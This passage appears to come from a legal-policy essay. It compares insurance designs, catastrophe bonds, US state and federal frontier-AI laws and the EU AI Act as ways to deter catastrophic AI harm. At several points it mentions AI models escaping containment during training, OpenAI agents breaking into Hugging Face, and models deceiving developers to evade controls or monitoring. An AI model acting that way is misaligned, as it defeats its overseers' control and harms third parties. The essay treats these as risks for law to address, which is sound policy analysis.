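Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Trout supports a mutual insurer, and has separately proposed that the government insure the risks private companies won't. Daniel Reti and Weil (2026) suggest catastrophe bonds in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*.

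| Design | Who sets the price | Who pays above the limit | If nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover scaled to capabilities | Private insurers | The developer, until its money runs out | Insurers never pay, so they have no reason to charge for it |
| Mutual owned by developers | The mutual | Victims or taxpayers, if the law caps liability | The same |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | The developer, until its money runs out | Investors have no reason to charge for it |
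| Government as last-resort insurer | The government, by surveying experts | Taxpayers | The developer has already paid its fees |

A legislature might scale the required insurance to a model's capabilities, for example $1 billion for a model that can help an amateur make a known biological weapon and $20 billion for a model that can help design a new one. Developers would then have a reason to test less thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, so outsiders would have to run the tests. The requirement would also have to begin before release, to cover a model escaping during training.

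Insurers would have no past catastrophes to base prices on, but they could model particular accidents and learn from near misses, as they did for nuclear power before Three Mile Island. When insurers compete for a developer's business, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to offer the lowest price. Trout thinks experienced insurers allow for this by charging more when they are uncertain. European rules also require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, which Trout thinks gives them a reason to study rare disasters. But a single 1 in 1,000 risk falls outside that standard. An insurer could collect premiums for it for decades and, if the catastrophe happened, be as judgment-proof as the developer.

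A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would face the same pricing problem with fewer customers, but it could examine the internal operations of all the major developers. Trout would make developers strictly liable for a narrow class of catastrophes, cap that liability, and protect everyone else from being sued, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear plants.

Insurers have used catastrophe bonds since the 1990s to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. For an AI developer, investors might put $1 billion into a safe account and receive interest plus a premium from the developer. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes toward the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back after a few years. If they thought the chance of disaster was 1 percent a year, the fair premium would be $10 million a year, but they would want more for a danger they understand poorly. If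 they demanded a 5 percent premium, the developer would pay $50 million a year. Better safeguards that persuaded them to accept 4 percent would save it $10 million a year.

A catastrophe bond's definition of the disaster affects whether and when it pays. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to pay for fighting epidemics in poor countries. The conditions for payment were so complicated that investors' money did not become available until April 2020, when Covid had already spread worldwide. An AI bond might be harder to write, because the developer could control the evidence of whether its model caused the damage.

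Investors would not ask to be paid for the risk of extinction, since they would have no use for the money. A bond could partly avoid this problem by paying out earlier, for example when an independent body confirms that a model has copied itself beyond its developer's control. Its price would then reflect the risk of an event that would come before at least some extinctions. The price would still not reflect the risk of a catastrophe that came without such a warning, a gap that Weil's punitive damages also leave.

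**The government as insurer.** Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that developers pay the government a yearly fee based on the risk each one creates. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers' own staff. For extinction, the fee is effectively a tax, much like the one Shavell suggested for a polluter. This is the only one of the four designs that charges for the risk directly.

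Nobody could check the experts' answers against the outcome, so Trout would use a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 40 percent of experts put the risk above 1 in 1,000, although on average they had predicted that only 25 percent would. The main part of each expert's score is

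- above 1 in 1,000: ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ 0.47
- at or below it: ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −0.22

Under certain assumptions, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect the others to do so too. But honest experts can all be wrong, and a developer's employees might understate the risk, accepting a low score to keep the fee down. For a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm, raising the estimated odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would raise the annual fee from $1 billion to $100 billion.

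Trout would spend the fees on safety research that developers also help to fund. Each project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions, so public money would favor projects that several developers support. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million. If one developer alone gave $4 million, the project would receive (√4)² = $4 million, with no public money.

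To set the fee, officials would have to estimate each developer's risk and notice when a precaution reduced it. A government that could do this would also know much of what it needs to regulate developers directly.

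## California's SB 1047 and the laws and bills that followed it

In 2024 California's legislature tried to regulate frontier developers directly through Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have let the state's attorney general go to court over a dangerous AI model before it had hurt anyone, a power known in the debate as pre-harm enforcement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Three states have since passed laws on frontier AI, but they mostly punish developers for hiding risks rather than for taking them.

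### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also applied to some adapted versions of these models if the extra training cost more than $10 million.

SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A large developer could pay for $500 million of damage, so the bill covered many disasters that ordinary liability can deter, as well as those it can't.

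Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to do four main things:

- protect the model against theft and misuse
- be able to shut it down promptly
- write a safety and security protocol, including tests and the conditions for a shutdown
- take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm

A shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy the developer controlled. If the developer had published the model's weights, copies on other people's computers would have kept running.

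The bill also forbade a developer to release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. This rule is close to negligence law, but without requiring that anyone be injured. California could have sued the company in the earlier example for poor containment even if its computer worm had never escaped.

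The attorney general could have asked for civil penalties, damages and court orders. A developer would have owed a penalty only if its violation had caused death, injury, or property damage or theft, or had amounted to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

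The bill would have let the attorney general seek an injunction over any violation, such as the lack of a working shutdown procedure, even if no threat was imminent. California courts also make it somewhat easier for a government to get an injunction under a statute like this. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a hazardous waste site, the state's Supreme Court held that if the government will probably win, a judge should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the injunction would do it grave or irreparable harm.

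Another clause dealt with part of the judgment-proof problem. If a developer and its affiliates had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability, a court could have made all of them pay.

### Anthropic's case for waiting until harm occurs

The July 2024 version of the bill went further. It would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance, and allowed the state to seek large penalties before any harm occurred. In a letter to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill unless legislators changed these provisions.

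Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing its safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company said that officials who had never built frontier models would probably do worse, and might force companies to spend money on the wrong precautions.

Anthropic proposed "deterrence" instead. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not dictate its contents. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a criminal had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop's manufacturer can't realistically stop a terrorist from using it to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

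This argument works well for accidents that a developer could pay for, and it matches Shavell's point about who knows more. But the letter was about catastrophes, and it did not explain how liability would deter a company from risking a harm far larger than its assets, or one that left no courts to hear a claim. Anthropic also thought its approach would appeal to people who doubt that catastrophic risk is real, because they could decline to take precautions "at their own peril", but they would also be endangering everyone else.

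Anthropic would have kept pre-harm enforcement only for companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol or lied about one, and for "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety".

Legislators accepted much of this in August. They dropped the Frontier Model Division, changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", and limited the attorney general's penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threats, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). In a second letter, to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. It still called the power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred "a vector for overreach".

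In the second letter, Anthropic also said it expected that AI could enable serious misuse within one to three years, and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry knew which practices worked. The two-to-three-year period began in August 2026.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. In his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it a "light touch" measure that codified promises the largest companies had already made. Some Democrats in Congress opposed it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" in how the bill worked.

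In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the size threshold. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

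The first objection has some merit, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of capability. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have updated the computing threshold, but not the $100 million minimum cost. Still, the possibility that small models are dangerous is more a reason to add a rule for them than to have no rule for large ones.

Newsom vetoed the bill but did not object in principle to enforcement before harm occurs. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said that consequences for bad actors must be enforceable. One of the bill's sponsors replied, in a statement released by Wiener's office, that catastrophic threats might develop quickly and that the veto was a gamble with public safety.

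### What three states enacted instead

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law took effect in January 2026. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and also limited most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), so it did not solve the problem that Newsom had given as his main reason for the veto. It left out SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk, shutdown requirement and compulsory audits.

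SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the level of harm that no company could pay for. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

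New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces that ban with requirements modeled on SB 53. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

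Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a framework start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

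| | SB 1047 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| What triggers a penalty | Harm, or an imminent threat | A missing document or incident report, a false statement, or a breach of the developer's own framework | The same | The same, or a missing audit |
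| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who may sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Does it forbid running an unreasonable risk? | Yes | Only if the developer's framework does | Only if the developer's framework does | Only if the developer's framework does |

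Under all three enacted laws, the state can fine a developer before anyone is harmed, usually for failing to tell the truth or keep a promise. Suppose one developer promises in its framework never to release a model with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it finds a 2 percent chance and releases the model anyway, it owes a fine. A second developer states in its framework that executives will weigh each case on its merits. If it also finds a 2 percent chance, publishes a summary of that finding, and releases its model, it has probably broken none of these laws.

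So a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. It can also weaken an existing framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In its second 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It wanted "harder incentives" as well. Anthropic (2025) nevertheless endorsed SB 53, which has few of them, citing the lessons of SB 1047. But SB 53 does make a developer's promises binding, unlike a voluntary policy.

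The Illinois audits check whether a developer has followed the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. Under the state senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, but not whether the model is safe enough to release. New York's law bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the law gives officials no power to reject it because a model is dangerous.

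### Near misses and the duty to report

SB 1047 would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in certain ways, including through a model that acted on its own without a user's request. SB 53 requires less reporting, because most of its categories of "critical safety incident" apply only if someone has died or been hurt, or a catastrophe has occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

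SB 53 might therefore not have required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI. New York and Illinois use the same definition but give developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Weil wants juries to consider near misses like this one, and insurers need to know about them to set prices.

SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. A plaintiff who needs evidence as specific as the soil tests in the Wilsonville case will probably have to get it from the developer through a lawsuit.

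### How much a $1 million fine matters

SB 53 applies in full once a developer's annual revenue reaches about $500 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer of that size, and 0.002 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which is 131,000 times the fine.

No realistic number of such fines would add up to the cost of an expensive precaution. In the earlier example, a precaution that cost $1 billion a year would halve a developer's risk of catastrophe. If skipping it broke the developer's own framework, California would have to prove 1,000 separate violations a year, each at the maximum penalty, for the fines to equal that cost. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model with $1 billion in computing costs could have brought a $100 million penalty, but only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent.

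Besides the fine, a developer can face a suit by investors if it makes a false statement about catastrophic risk. If someone is later injured, a breach of the developer's published framework would help prove negligence. A company that wants business or government customers may also care a good deal about being caught breaking the law. But these pressures work best against accidents that leave customers, investors and courts in place.

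New York and Illinois both state that their laws create no private right to sue. California's law only bars anyone except the attorney general from suing for the civil penalty. That might let the nonprofits in San Francisco argue, under the Unfair Competition Law, that a developer that broke its own framework committed an unlawful business practice. The companies would answer that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the state. Even if the nonprofits won, a judge would most likely order the developer to follow its framework, a much narrower order than a freeze.

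### The federal proposals of autumn 2026

The main AI safety bill before Congress in autumn 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

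Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A judge in Washington would make the decision, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

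The evidence would come largely from outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. DLA Piper (2026) describes a stricter federal proposal, under which the government would license and oversee the auditors. It also describes a new Virginia law that requires state officials to study such a system.

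The draft would also override some state AI laws. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The wording could affect the lawsuits in Florida and California. New York's and Illinois's laws preserve existing legal remedies, so a state could still sue a developer there for public nuisance. A broad federal override could end such suits and replace them with a narrow federal power. That is probably the best argument for Hashim's view that the draft would make a release harder to stop.

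In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed considerably stronger measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

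Amodei's plan would cover training, while the leaked draft covers a model's release or use. This difference matters if a model might escape during training or internal testing. The waiting period is easier to enforce than a rule about risk, because an official needs to know only what a model can do and when the company began using it, and no one has to prove that the model is dangerous.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current two-year Congress ends in January, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it.

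### What "imminent" means in a statute

The federal government can enforce a statute without showing an injury of its own, so Article III would not stop it from acting against a risk. If Congress required the risk to be imminent, it would be choosing to impose on the government much the same obstacle that the Constitution imposes on private plaintiffs.

One hypothetical model has a 60 percent chance of causing $2 billion of damage through a cyberattack within the next month. Another has a 1 percent chance each year of helping someone release a pathogen that kills a million people. Each life is valued at $10 million, as before.

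| | Cyberattack | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 60% within a month | 1% a year |
| Harm if it happens | $2 billion | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm | $1.2 billion | $100 billion a year |
| Likely result if harm must be imminent | Block the model | Allow it |
| Likely result under SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" | Block the model | Block the model |

The expected harm from the second model is more than 80 times larger. Under the draft, however, a judge has no reason to accept a lower probability once the possible harm passes $1 billion or 50 victims. Justice Ryan wanted to replace this fixed threshold with a sliding scale.

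The developer's lawyers could also break the danger into steps, as the Supreme Court did in *Clapper*. Few judges would call the harm imminent, even if each step seemed plausible: a terrorist gets access to the model, its safeguards fail, and the pathogen is released.

Waiting until the danger is imminent also leaves little time to act. If the developer has already published the model's weights, no order can recall them. An evaluator may never be able to foresee the harm if the model behaves well until it can do serious damage.

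Courts have sometimes read "imminent" more broadly. A federal law on hazardous waste allows orders against an "imminent and substantial endangerment". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court said this means a threat that exists now, even if people will not feel its effects until later. According to news reports, Anthropic's draft refers to an imminent risk, not imminent harm, and SB 1047 used similar wording. A judge could hold that a model poses an imminent risk as soon as its developer is ready to release it. But a developer would surely argue for the stricter meaning, and Congress could avoid the dispute by defining the word or leaving it out.

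There is a serious reason to set a high bar, since a government that can block any model it considers unreasonably risky might use that power against a company whose politics it dislikes. Requiring officials to persuade a judge reduces this danger. But Congress could keep the judge and require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is greater. It could also require developers to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, as the owner of a nuclear plant must do before running a reactor. Uncertainty about the risk would then count against release, rather than favoring the developer as it does under an imminence test.

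### Objections to acting before harm

Anthropic's 2024 argument about ignorance is weaker now that developers, outside evaluators and governments have had two more years to test frontier models. It still has some force, because researchers have no agreed test for alignment. But some of the same ignorance would remain under Anthropic's alternative, since a court would have to decide after a disaster whether a developer's protocol had met the best practices of its time. The court would know what had gone wrong, but it would be too late to prevent the disaster.

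Others worry that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established developers can afford compliance more easily than newcomers can. The state laws limit this problem by applying most of their duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but a company just above that threshold must pay for the same documents and audits as one a hundred times its size.

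Capture could also happen through the evaluators. Illinois forbids developers to make an auditor's payment depend on the result, and Anthropic's draft has a similar rule, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a fix in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. The danger of an AI model is harder to measure than smoke, but a state could choose and pay AI auditors in the same way.

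Legislation is also slow. Illinois's first audits will come more than three years after the veto of SB 1047. Anthropic forecast in 2024 that serious misuse might become possible during a period that will have ended by then. This delay is a reason to let officials update the rules, as New York does for reporting requirements, but it is hardly a reason to rely on tort law, which is at least as slow.

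The strength of the objection about innovation depends heavily on the rule. SB 1047 covered only models that took more than $100 million worth of computing to train, and Anthropic, which would have had to comply, thought the burden was manageable. A 90-day wait could cost a leading developer far more than any of the state laws do, especially if foreign rivals do not have to wait. But a developer that uses the 90 days to test a model may find a fault before the model has helped to build its successor.

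## The European Union's liability directive and AI Act

The European Union applies liability and regulation to AI at the same time. A new directive on product liability makes developers pay for certain injuries even if they were careful. The AI Act, a regulation, lets officials demand safety measures before anyone is injured. (An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member countries, while a directive requires each country to change its own law.)

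### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear what counted as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Models already on sale stay under the old rules unless the developer later modifies them substantially. Some countries were late in changing their laws. Five days before the deadline, Austria's parliament had not received a government bill (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

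Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or the developer's servers. OpenAI is still contesting that point in the United States. But information is not a product, so a developer sued over a chatbot's dangerous advice may argue that the advice was only information, like the contents of an e-book. Free open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside commercial activity. This exemption might protect a university that publishes a model's weights, but a company that publishes them to win customers has a weaker case.

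The injured person has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A defective product is still defective if it carries a warning. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. It also owes full compensation even if someone else contributed to the damage, such as a hacker who exploited a flaw in the product.

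However, a developer owes nothing if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. Because there is no agreed test for alignment, this defense might succeed for some of the failures that people fear most. Member countries may remove the defense for particular kinds of products.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use only for work or for data they use even partly for work. Someone whose AI agent deletes the family photos could recover the cost of restoring them. Because Hugging Face is a company, it could not use the Directive to claim for the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

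Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if

- the developer fails to disclose that evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

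If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

### Why a risk still gives no claim

These rules do not help a person whom AI has not yet harmed. The Directive gives a right to compensation only to people who have suffered a listed kind of damage, and a 1 percent chance of death is not listed. A person whose fear of AI becomes a diagnosed illness has suffered damage, but would have to show that a defect in a particular product caused it. The Directive provides for compensation but not for orders to stop an activity.

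Some people whom AI has already harmed would have no claim under the Directive either. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. If the computer worm in the earlier example wiped thousands of home computers but came from a model that a European company was still testing, the owners could not use the Directive. They would have to sue under their own country's law and would usually have to prove that the company was at fault.

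The Directive forbids countries to cap a manufacturer's liability, whereas the Price-Anderson Act caps liability for nuclear plants. But the Directive does not require insurance, so a developer can still be judgment-proof. If the liable company is insolvent, a country may compensate the victims from a fund, preferably one that taxpayers do not finance.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission, the Union's executive, proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume that a developer's fault led to an AI system's harmful output if that link was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault and that the output caused the damage. Companies as well as individuals could have used the rule, and it was not limited to products on the market.

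The proposed directive would also have let courts order developers to disclose evidence about "high-risk" systems. The AI Act defines these mainly by their use, in areas such as hiring and policing, so the disclosure rule might not have covered a general-purpose model in testing. The directive would have made it easier to sue after harm, but it would not have created a claim for a risk that had not yet caused any.

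The Commission withdrew the proposed liability directive in 2025, officially because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the Union more competitive. When the European Parliament debated AI in October 2026, Socialist and Green members wanted liability rules back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called for an act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. That is a reasonable answer about prevention, but fines under the AI Act do not compensate people who are harmed.

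### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering its autonomy, test results and number of business users (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). This power partly answers Newsom's objection that a size threshold misses dangerous small models.

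The developer of such a model must

- test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior,
- assess and reduce its systemic risks,
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and
- protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. Unlike the American state laws, the Act requires developers to reduce risk even if they have promised nothing. But under the code, developers still propose which risks are acceptable.

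The Union amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The systemic-risk duties remain in force. On August 2, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce them. The Omnibus also gave the office sole responsibility for AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

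The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It needs a serious and well-supported concern, but the danger does not have to be imminent, whereas the bill that Anthropic drafted for the US Congress would require imminent danger. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

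The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The fine alone would justify a precaution that costs $1 billion a year if skipping it carried more than a two-in-three chance each year of the maximum penalty. Few developers would expect to be fined that often, but losing the European market could cost them much more than the fine.

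Approved consumer organizations may also be able to enforce the Act. Another EU directive lets them ask a court to stop breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act, without proving that any consumer has lost anything. The four nonprofits in San Francisco would find that rule much easier to meet than California's. But the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so a developer would argue that such groups can sue only over other parts of the Act.

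### What the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's agent incidents. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The first requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

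According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. As of December 6, the Commission had said only that it was assessing their replies. It had not found that either company broke the law.

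### Whether the Act reaches a model in testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The incidents happened during testing, so it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it clearly does not. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting a model into service.

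An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official considers the Act enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as it did when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which has customers in the Union. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Act's wording supports both sides. The exemption is broad, which favors the companies. But the duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development, and the word "development" would have little effect if the Act never covered anything before release. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to hold developers responsible for how they developed the models they release, but not for models they never release. On that reading, some of the most dangerous systems could remain outside the Act.

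| Situation | Product Liability Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model in testing is badly contained but has not escaped | No claim | Exempt, even in the Commission official's view |
| It escapes and harms people in the Union | No claim if the developer never put it on the market or into service | Disputed |
| A model on the market is dangerous but has harmed nobody | No claim | The Commission can require safeguards or withdraw it |
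| A model on the market injures someone | Claim if it was defective | The Commission can also fine a developer that broke its duties |

The AI Act therefore probably leaves a gap before a model is released, even if the Commission wins the dispute. A company with poor containment would face no enforcement until a model escaped, much as it owes no damages for negligence until someone is harmed. California's SB 1047 would have avoided this gap by applying its main duties before training began.

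The gap matters more if companies do not release their best models. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research. The Commission cannot withdraw a model from the market if the model was never released there. A developer could even stop selling in Europe and continue training in California, and a catastrophe that began there might still reach Europe.

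The Act probably still has some influence on models before release. A company that plans to sell a model in the Union has to be ready to test, secure and document it, and is likely to start that work during development. But the company may have little reason to finish before launch, and a model could escape months earlier.

### A duty of care that begins with training

Kierans and colleagues argue that a developer's duty of care should begin at the earliest stages of development, because a general-purpose model can become dangerous before anyone decides how to use it. They want outside audits and monitoring from that point, and records of how the developer weighed safety against other aims.

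They also argue that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force in the United States. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat unseaworthy because it had no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse skipping a cheap safety test because its rivals skip it too. This would help a plaintiff prove carelessness, but the plaintiff would still need an actual loss, such as the sunken cargo for which the tug's owner was liable.

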